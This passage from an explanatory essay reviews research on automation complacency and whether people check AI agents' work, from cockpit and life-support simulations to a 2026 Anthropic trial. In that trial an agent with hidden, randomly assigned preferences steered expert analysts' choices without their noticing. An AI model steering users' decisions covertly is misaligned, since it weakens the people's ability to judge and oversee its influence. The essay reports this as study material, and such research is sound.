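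The experiments described so far tested whether people notice that a system is wrong. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how well people could carry on after a system stopped working. In a navigation task with an expert system, people who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide after the system failed.

The experiments varied how much of the decision people gave up. At the lowest level of automation, people chose a route themselves. At the next, the expert system made recommendations and the person chose. At the "consensual" level, the system chose and acted if the person agreed. At the level above that, it acted unless the person objected, and at full automation the person had no part in the choice. The consensual level is the closest these early experiments came to an agent that requests confirmation, although people approved one decision at a time instead of a whole series.

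Automation harmed some parts of situation awareness more than others. People who had left the decisions to the system reported the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they did worse on questions about what those facts meant. The employee with the Edinburgh booking has the same difficulty, which a test covering only what was on the screen would not detect.

The experiment is less informative about silent errors. When the expert system failed, people knew it had failed and that the next decision was theirs. The employee gets no such signal. An obvious breakdown may slow a decision, but if nobody notices an error, there may never be a decision at all. The expert system was also far simpler than an AI agent. It dealt with one kind of choice and did not rewrite the question as it went along.

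### From giving information to choosing actions

If the harm comes from losing control of decisions, the kind of work a system takes over should matter more than whether there is any automation at all. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 earlier experiments.

They used a common division of automation into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the Edinburgh case, finding both of the organisers' messages is collecting information, and working out that the second replaces the first is analysing it. Picking a train is choosing an action, and paying for it is carrying it out. A system has a higher "degree of automation" if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

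Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and compared the results. More automation generally meant better performance and less workload while the automation worked, but worse performance and lower situation awareness when it failed. Researchers sometimes call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The harm seemed to grow unevenly and was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. This fits Endsley and Kiris's point about passive processing, since people given only an analysis must still decide what to do. For example, an agent that displayed both messages and pointed out the change of month would leave the employee to name the dates.

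The boundary is a useful guide, but it is less exact than it sounds. Ranks put conditions in order without measuring the distance between them, so a small difference in one experiment counts the same as a large one in another. Not every experiment measured every outcome, which leaves less evidence about failures than the figure of 18 suggests. Designers also often add later stages on top of earlier ones, so a system that chooses actions usually does more in total than one that only analyses. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of the kind of automation from the effect of the amount.

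Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant, and reported that it was absent. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

Both sides are partly right. Operators in a real control room have years of training, colleagues beside them and several independent displays of the plant's state, which might all protect them from losing track. But an experiment can show that people recover well from a failure only if it includes a failure that the automation would otherwise have hidden. The laboratory tasks may be the closer comparison for AI agents, at least for ordinary users. The employee booking a trip has no operator's licence or second set of instruments,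 and can check the agent's work only in the inbox, which they must think to open.

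## Does a run of correct steps make people stop checking?

Students in Skitka's experiments followed wrong instructions from an aid that was usually right. The experiments can't show whether the aid's earlier successes made the students less careful, because everyone who used it had much the same history with it. To find out, experimenters have to give people different histories with the aid and then show them the same error.

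### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a flight simulation. Forty people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either low or high through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

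After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people using a system whose reliability changed. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and Merritt and colleagues cite this result to show that divided attention matters.

How often the routine was right does not explain this very well on its own. If people had learned only its average reliability, the group with changing reliability should have performed between the two constant groups. It did better than the constant groups taken together, even though some people in those groups had a routine that was always poor. Perhaps people stay aware that a routine can fail when it gets worse every 20 minutes, but get used to one that fails at a steady rate.

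Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

### Recording which data people opened

People can miss an error even when they are checking, so Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin measured checking directly, using a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an alarm went off and an automated aid offered a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The readings needed to confirm it were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, confirming the diagnosis took two to four specific readings, so the researchers could tell from the computer's log whether someone had opened all of them before accepting it.

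In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students on this system. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the rest used one of three versions of the aid. The most automated version diagnosed the fault, listed the repairs and carried them out once the participant confirmed, similar to an AI agent that asks for final confirmation. All three versions gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours and then a wrong one.

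Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

However, the log shows that the students were still checking. Before the wrong diagnosis, they opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this figure did not fall significantly over the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, so they seem to have learned which checks they could safely drop.

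The students were less thorough when checking took more work. For the hardest faults, they had to open readings, adjust the system and watch what happened. Those with the most automated aid often skipped the adjustments. The students had spent hours in training, including an explicit warning to check the aid, so ordinary users of an AI agent may well check less.

### Opening the right data and still missing the error

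Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace and apparently noticed nothing different.

They might instead have seen the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway. To find out, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as each one had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary data. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. Only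 one student knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Five people are too few to say how common it is, but the log recorded these students opening the readings. The interviews with pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared could not show whether the pilots had looked. The students might still have forgotten a number and given a plausible one when asked, although they had only just seen it.

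So an employer can't judge how carefully an employee checked by whether they opened the organisers' message. Someone expecting to read "February" may open a message that gives March dates, glance at it and approve the booking.

### One failure and many successes

The second experiment also varied what students saw the aid do before its final wrong diagnosis. Half saw it give five correct diagnoses, and half saw it give 20. In each half, some also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

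| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| A wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept the wrong one. Seeing the aid fail early made them much less likely to accept it. Of the 44 people who had seen it fail, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

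The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others, and neither group's checking declined significantly over two hours. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students stayed cautious even as their trust returned.

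A longer run showed no effect, which counts against the simplest version of learned expectation. But the groups were small, and the true effect could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. Five successes may also have been enough to cause most of the drop in checking. By Laplace's formula, the apparent risk of an error falls from 1/2 to 1/7 after five correct diagnoses, and another 15 lower it only to 1/22.

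Seeing an aid fail seems to make people check it more than hearing that it might. In an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with the same kind of simulation, some people saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might. Those who had seen the failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly.

What people learn can be quite narrow, though. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. The other half received only a warning. When the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults before. The next time it missed one, the two groups did about equally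 well, apparently because the warned students had learned something from the first miss that the warning had not taught them.

Yet students who had seen missed alarms in training did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students accepted it, and the groups did not differ. By then every student had experienced at least two missed alarms. They had learned that the aid's alarms were unreliable, but this had not made them more suspicious of its diagnoses.

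A visible mistake may therefore help less than hoped with the Edinburgh booking. If the agent misspells the employee's name at step seven, the employee may check every name on the last screen but not the date.

### Three right or three wrong at the start

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested first impressions on a much larger scale in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which the Harvard Data Science Review published in 2026. They asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each below a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to mark each claimed figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves so they could decide which ones were wrong.

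The first three figures were all correct for a randomly chosen half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong, in random order.

The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people judged the last seven, and people who started with three correct figures were not noticeably more likely to accept a wrong one later. The experiment was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between other groups, so any lasting effect of the first three figures was probably small.

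A clean run could still affect whether people catch the first error after it. Three is a short run, and more than half of the remaining figures were wrong, so even people with a perfect start soon met many errors. Any extra confidence could have vanished within a table or two. It would be most likely to show in how people handled the first wrong figure they saw after the opening three, but Beck and colleagues couldn't check this because their software had not recorded the order in which each participant saw the tables.

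Participants sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have been getting better at the task or losing patience with it. The same three tables always came first, so the later ones may instead have been quicker to read.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree with the AI. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did, so they accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct answers. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

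Disagreeing at the end of a guided task usually takes much more effort than typing a number. In a booking task, for example, it means redoing the whole booking, whereas rejecting the date at step two would have taken almost no effort. People might therefore object less at the end even if their trust in the agent has not changed.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect either. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

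The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, as they did the first three figures, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other relevant ways. Scepticism also helps when four figures in seven are wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, a sceptic's extra false alarms could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught. Still, the result suggests that the opening tables may have mattered so little partly because people arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples were not enough to change.

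Whether participants caught an error depended more on how easy it was to recognise than on any of the experimental conditions. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. A figure from the wrong year is much like a booking for the wrong month, but the participants had the correct figure in the same table, while the employee would have to open another message.

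### Rare errors are easier to miss

When a system is usually right, its errors are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things even when no machine is advising them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on screening airport baggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

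People miss rare targets more often partly because they give up sooner when they seldom find anything. They also seem to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses may happen because people have got used to pressing "no" and press it by mistake. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that with harder images, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

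This affects professionals too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

People can catch a smaller share of errors and still miss fewer in total when errors are rarer. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss about 35 tools if half of the images had one, but only three if one in 100 did. Similarly, a more accurate agent may leave its users with fewer undetected errors, even though they catch a smaller share of them. An employer who tests people in a trial with many planted mistakes may wrongly assume that they will catch errors as well in ordinary use.

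In a related study, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people use a decision aid to choose uncrewed vehicles for simulated missions. The aid was right either 65% or 90% of the time. People with the more reliable aid were faster and more accurate overall, but more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong. Showing them more of how the aid had reached its answer did not solve this problem.

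### Separating past success, time and rarity

After two hours with a good system, a person has seen a long run of correct results, has had few errors to find, and may be tired. Each could make them check less carefully. When people reviewing an AI agent's code catch fewer errors late in a long session, it is hard to know which of the three is responsible. Most experiments have this problem to some degree.

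| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | Constant or alternating reliability | How recently people had met a cluster of failures |
| Life-support simulation | 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the error | Time on task: 30 minutes or two hours |
| Life-support simulation | Whether the aid failed at the start | How common its errors seemed |
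| Emissions tables | First three figures right or wrong | The total number of errors: four or seven in ten |
| Search for tools | The share of images with a tool | The length of the runs without one |

Students did not appear to be less careful with 20 diagnoses than with five, although both the longer run and the longer session should have made them so. But the longer session also gave them more practice at reading the system, which may have hidden some loss of care.

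To isolate the effect of past success, an experimenter could give two groups 100 bookings to check and compare how they handle the same wrong date in booking 80. The previous error would be in booking 77 for one group and booking 40 for the other. By then, both groups would have worked for the same length of time and seen the same number of errors, so only the length of the run of correct bookings would differ. The experimenter would have to point out each earlier error in case people had missed it.

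Time on task is simpler to test. Some people would do an hour of unrelated work first, and then everyone would check the same short series of bookings. To test whether people check less when errors are rare, the experimenter would vary the total number of errors, but compare how often people caught only those errors that came at the same point in the session and after equally long runs without an error.

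People's expectations of an aid can also change without any successes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people heard that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, when it was actually right 75% of the time for everyone. The groups ended up with different estimates of its reliability. But more accurate estimates may not improve checking. The paper also cites research in which changes in how reliable people thought an aid was did not predict whether they caught its failures.

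Zhang and colleagues asked students to sort shapes using aids of differing reliability. An aid's reliability affected the students less when the aids appeared in random order than when each had its own session. Something similar may happen with an AI agent, which might be excellent at filling in forms but poor at telling an old message from a new one. If these steps are mixed together, the user may form a single impression of the agent and apply it to both kinds of step.

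All of these experiments used problems whose answers did not depend on each other, so a guided task would need a further test. Three groups could see the same final screen with the wrong month: one after watching the agent make that booking, one after watching it make other bookings correctly, and one after spending the same time on unrelated work. If the first two groups missed the error equally often and the third missed it less, the agent's record would be enough to explain the weaker checking. If only the first group often missed it, the cause would be having followed that particular booking.

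## Does it matter whether the person or the system goes first?

In the Edinburgh case, the agent chose February before the employee had thought about the dates. If the employee had already written the March dates in a diary, the booking summary would have contradicted the diary. Experimenters have tested whether this order matters, mostly with one decision at a time.

### Pilots who found a route already on the screen

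In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which they had to find another route for an airliner as thunderstorms built up ahead, weighing safety against time and fuel. The pilots could see current weather maps and a forecast for an hour ahead.

Ten pilots had a program that let them sketch routes on a map and calculated the fuel and arrival time for each route. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had the same tools, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

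The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments on the first problem show how differently they began. A pilot who could only sketch routes drew one detour north of a line of storms and another to the south. While drawing the southern one, he thought the storm might move further south than forecast, and shifted his route to allow for that. A pilot who could request a route studied the radar and decided to go north before asking the computer, which then proposed roughly the route he had in mind. A pilot with the automatic version was shown a northern route from the start and began by comparing time estimates.

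In the third problem, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated the forecast as certain. Experienced pilots know that storms stray from their forecast paths. Yet pilots who received the suggestion at the outset were more likely to end up with the poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own, even though they had the same knowledge and weather maps. The pilot who moved his southern detour thought about the forecast's uncertainty because he was drawing a line past the storm. This suggests that pilots who were given a route may not have applied what they knew because they hadn't drawn it themselves.

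To test whether order matters, it is fairer to compare the automatic version with the one that let pilots request a route than with plain sketching, because the pilots who sketched received no suggestion at all. With ten pilots in each group, though, this comparison can detect only large differences. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and how much flying they had done. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground.

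### Clinicians who answer before or after the computer

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the order more directly. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. In one arrangement, the radiologists saw the tool's findings along with the image. In the other, they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the findings and could then revise it.

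Radiologists who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They had become more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the tool, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they rated the tool as less useful. Recording a provisional answer did not slow them down overall.

An employee who first writes down the right month will probably notice when the agent books the wrong one. But an employee who writes down the wrong month from memory may overrule an agent that has read the latest message correctly. Whether answering first improves the outcome depends on how often the person is right when the two disagree.

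A trial with a language model found no harm from letting the system go first. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases. Some saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. A comparison group used conventional reference sources. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison group averaged 75%, and the model alone scored 90%.

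The result is encouraging about accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether clinicians were thinking independently. With a model that scores 90%, a clinician could have beaten all three groups by copying every answer. Testing whether the model's mistakes are harder to catch when it goes first would require looking separately at the cases it got wrong, and there are few of those with a model this accurate. Clinicians in both groups that used the model also received a written comparison of their opinion with the model's, which pointed out disagreements. This may have offset some of the effect of seeing the model's answer first.

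Someone else had already defined the question for the pilots and clinicians, and they had the evidence in front of them. In a guided task, the system may also have chosen the evidence the person sees.

### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

The October 2026 trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues at Anthropic comes closest to testing this. Its 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board's threshold was a productivity increase of about 3% to 4%.

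Farms had chosen whether to enrol, so the analysts could not simply compare enrolled farms with the rest. They had to make several choices with no single right answer. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The last column gives an example of why each choice can matter.

| Decision | The two options | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Farms may grow more by spending more |
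| How to compare farms | Adjust for existing differences between farms, or compare how much each group changed over time | Enrolled farms may have been better run from the start |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only enrolled farms | Farms that volunteered may benefit more than others would |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | Large and small farms may benefit differently |
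| What to recommend | Extend the service, or discontinue it | This is the final recommendation |

Coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the trial, describes the agent's hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts worked with the agent for about an hour.

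The agent's opinions were random, so they could not reflect what the analysts already believed. Yet the analysts matched them 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst took a position. KIberblick reports that many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent seldom overturned a considered judgement. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

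Some analysts did commit to a side first, but this protected them less than one might hope. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other side, and were 53 percentage points less likely to switch (implying a rate of about 7%) when it agreed with them.

This evidence about order is weaker than it may seem because nobody assigned analysts to speak first, and those who did may have known or cared more about the decision. They may also have switched because the agent's argument was good. A follow-up trial could keep the coin flips and require half the analysts to write down each choice before the agent gave its view.

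### Can four early choices decide the recommendation?

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its opinion there moved the analysts' choices by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the opinion had no effect, a result at least this strong would still occur about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, even though the analysts seem to have kept that decision, the most important one, for themselves. When Herdagdelen and colleagues left out the agent's opinion on the recommendation in an exploratory analysis, its assigned opinions on the four analytical decisions still predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

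The likely explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that enrolled farms grow 5% more per hectare but spend 3% more, so their yield per unit of cost rises by only about 2%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare would find that the service meets the board's threshold, while one who measures yield per unit of cost would find that it does not. Each would recommend accordingly. The agent doesn't need to argue for either recommendation, because the choice of measure has already determined it.

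If this explanation is right, telling the analysts to review the recommendation more carefully would have helped little unless they had also reconsidered which measure to use.

How strongly the 82% supports this explanation depends on how the researchers made the prediction. Four coin flips can fall in 16 ways, so with 50 analysts there are only about three for each combination. If the researchers predicted the most common recommendation for each combination and tested those predictions on the same 50 analysts, they would be right about three-quarters of the time even if the coin flips had no effect, because small groups often agree by chance. 82% is only slightly better than that. It would be much stronger evidence if the researchers made the prediction by running the analysis in all 16 ways and checking which results cleared the threshold, or if the prediction held for analysts whose answers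 weren't used to make it.

Random assignment rules out analysts' temperament as an explanation for the link. In an ordinary survey, cautious analysts might both choose cautious methods and recommend discontinuing the service, so the methods would predict the recommendation without causing it. A coin flip is unrelated to temperament, so if the link is more than chance, the agent's early opinions caused it. They could still have done so in more than one way, since arguments about which farms to count may also have influenced an analyst's view of the whole service.

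In the trial, analysts given the agent's opinion were 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110). The agent's clearest effect was on how analysts arrived at the estimate.

### Whose decision did the analysts think it was?

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been right that they made the last decision themselves, because the agent's direct influence on the recommendation was fairly weak, even though the coin flips predicted their answers well. But they could not easily see how much the earlier decisions had left for them to decide.

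The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire. No one guessed that the agent's opinions had been assigned. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, so a manager could not have used confidence to identify those who had thought for themselves.

Written justifications would not have helped the manager much either, since most analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and few mentioned the agent. They were not necessarily being evasive, because someone persuaded by a colleague to measure yield per hectare will usually defend the choice by talking about yields and may see no reason to mention the colleague. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

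People also misjudge such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted it, while the estate agents largely insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

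Organisations normally treat a signed recommendation as evidence that a qualified person reached a judgement independently, but KIberblick reports the researchers' concern that a signature may no longer be good evidence of this. Ordinary review would not catch the problem, because a reviewer looking for mistakes will find none in a defensible choice.

Outside the trial, where agents are not randomly assigned preferences, different users' agents might well share the same ones. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favour anything, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose a company asks three analysts to evaluate the service separately, and all three use this agent. If they defer to it as often as the participants did, their reports will tend to agree. The company might then treat the reports as independent confirmations, even though they largely repeat the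 agent's usual preference.

### Deference without a right answer

The 86% does not measure over-reliance, because both options were always defensible. The same analysts might have resisted a clear error far more, and it might have been harder for the agent to argue honestly for one.

The agent also pushed harder than a typical one might, because it was instructed to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. People who knew the cooperative well might have had firmer views about what to measure. According to IT之家, none of research experience, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 people doing one task on invented data, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

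Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, which stops researchers from choosing their main tests after seeing the results. But they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect on the analytical decisions, which is too large to be a product of selective testing. It matters more for borderline results, such as the 17-point result, which call for more caution.

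Anthropic also makes the agent it studied, and it chose the task. The main finding is somewhat easier to believe because it is unflattering to a company that sells such agents. Other results from the same trial were much more favourable. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An independent group should check these figures in particular, but if they are right, the analysts who used AI gave up some independence but produced much sounder work.

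That trade-off may be less favourable in other tasks. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more of the test completed more of it, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result. However, participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been the least able to solve the problem or recognise a bad answer.

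Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that were checking whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. A leading AI both goes first and does more of the work, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the order. The results do suggest that the benefit in the farming task, where analysts with the agent made far fewer serious mistakes, will not appear in every kind of analysis.

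## Is checking less a bias or a sensible saving of effort?

The analysts who deferred to Claude Code still produced sounder work than those without AI, so relying on a system is not always a mistake. Checking takes time, and most checks of a good system only confirm that it was right. Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists consider it adaptive to check an aid's advice less when the aid has a good record.

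### When is a check worth making?

A check is worth making when the average loss it prevents, *p* × *d* × *L*, is greater than the effort it takes, *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would catch the error, and *L* is the loss if the error stands.

In the Edinburgh case, suppose that a wrong booking wastes the whole £400, and that a proper check takes ten minutes and catches half of all mistakes. If the employee's time is worth £30 an hour, the check costs £5, so it saves money on average when the chance that the booking is wrong is above 2.5%.

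If the agent gets each of the eight steps wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one step will be wrong on 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of trips. A check is then worth 0.077 × 0.5 × £400, or about £15, which is three times its cost. If the agent gets only 0.1% of steps wrong, 0.8% of trips will have a mistake and a check will be worth about £1.60. The employee should then press the button without checking, even though this will occasionally waste £400.

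People can easily get this wrong in a guided task. An employee who knows that the agent gets 1% of steps wrong may treat the purchase as one more step and assume that the booking has a 1% chance of being wrong. They would then value the check at £2 and skip it, when it is worth £15.

The calculation changes if one cause can make several steps fail together, because the same number of wrong steps then occurs on fewer trips. In the extreme case, all eight steps fail together on one trip in 100, so a check really is worth only £2.

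| Errors per step | How errors fall | Trips with an error | Value of a £5 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Independently | 7.7% | About £15 |
| 1% | All on the same trips | 1% | £2 |
| 0.1% | Independently | 0.8% | About £1.60 |

With a 1% error rate, the right decision depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. The employee would benefit more from knowing how often whole bookings go wrong than how often single steps do.

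Errors can also cluster in particular kinds of trip. Suppose the agent gets dates wrong only when a meeting has moved, and then 20% of the time. If meetings move on one trip in 20, its overall error rate for dates is 1%, but for the Edinburgh trip it is 20%, which makes a check worth £40. An employee who remembers that the organisers moved the meeting should check the booking, however good the agent's average record is.

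The value of *d* matters just as much. An employee who is out of the loop might catch only one mistake in ten, because they do not know what to look for. The check would then be worth about £3 but cost £5, even with a 1% error rate per step. Skipping it would be reasonable, and telling the employee to be more careful would mostly waste their time.

A narrower check can be worth making even when the agent is very reliable. Opening the organisers' latest message takes half a minute, or about 25p of the employee's time. If this catches nine in ten wrong dates, the check is worth 36p even when the agent gets only 0.1% of dates wrong.

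### Complacent by what standard?

If skipping a check can be right, a missed error does not prove that someone checked too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers often called people complacent without first working out how much monitoring would have been optimal.

Even a person who monitors a system in the best possible way will miss some faults. Suppose a pilot has so many instruments to watch that the best strategy is to glance at one gauge once a minute. If a fault shows on that gauge for only ten seconds, the pilot will miss it five times in six. According to Moray and Inagaki, to call this behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real problem may be poor system design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, which questions how accident investigators use the word, quotes this passage.

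Aerossurance also describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back safely from their work site while trains were running. They assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had been a factor.

The rule allows a more precise diagnosis. One uneventful walk is very weak evidence of how likely someone is to meet a train, and someone could have been killed, so even a small chance justified stopping the trains. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, similarly recommends asking whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it.

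Researchers can answer Moray and Inagaki by measuring what people look at and comparing it with a standard. Manzey's group did this with the simulated life-support system. Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had opened every reading they needed, so they met the standard even though their mistake made them look complacent.

However, that standard ignores the effort that checking takes. A student who skipped one reading after 18 correct diagnoses did not verify everything, but the effort saved may have justified the risk. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* accounts for this effort. It describes the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates a penalty for how people actually divided theirs.

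The model gave a mixed result when applied to data from an earlier experiment. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than people in other conditions, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

In the model, the best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule for checking, a lower error rate always makes a check less valuable. The same person can therefore be complacent by one reasonable standard and not by another, depending on which downsides each standard includes. A researcher who calls someone complacent needs to state those downsides as well as count how often the person checks.

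### Making checks cheaper

If people skip checks partly to save effort, they should check more when checking is easier or pays better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people.

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

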